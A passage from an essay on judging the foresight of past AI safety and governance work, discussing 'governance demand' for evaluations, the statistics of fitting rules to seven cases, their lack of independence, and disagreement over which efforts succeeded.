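Some work avoids much of this conflict because its users want it for reasons other than profit. Critch distinguishes customer demand from "governance demand", the social and political pressure on companies to produce or avoid certain effects. Few customers would pay for a test of whether a model can copy itself, so companies had little reason to invent one, but a government institute adopted the idea within a few years. Governance demand is less dependable than a market. The second Trump administration told the American institute to focus on weapons and cyberattacks, and a company can remove a test from its own policy.

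### Seven kinds of work are too few

A worthless rule can fit a short history by luck. If four worthless rules each had a 50% chance of matching the outcome in any one of seven cases, a single rule would have a 23% chance of fitting at least five cases, and there would be a 64% chance that at least one of the four did. The real test is even easier to pass, because people proposed many of these rules after they knew the outcomes.

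The seven cases aren't independent either. Christiano was involved in RLHF, evaluations and safety frameworks, and Open Philanthropy funded MIRI, CSET and RAND. ChatGPT made politicians interested in evaluations, frameworks and compute thresholds at the same time. If language models had stalled in 2021, all of this work would look much less far-sighted, and other people's work might look far-sighted instead. Ord (2022) similarly argues that we can't assume developing a technology like the atomic bomb a second time would go the same way. He suggests reading the bomb's history as another traveller's account of a nearby country rather than as a map.

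There is also no agreed list of successes. It is fairly clear what developers and governments adopted, but people still disagree about whether RLHF, the chip controls and the founding of Anthropic did more good than harm. Whether a rule that picks all three is excellent or terrible therefore depends on who is judging.

More forecasts like Critch's would help, especially if forecasters included proposals that never got funding and stated what result would count as failure. Open Philanthropy did part of this in 2016 by publishing its doubts about MIRI along with the grant.
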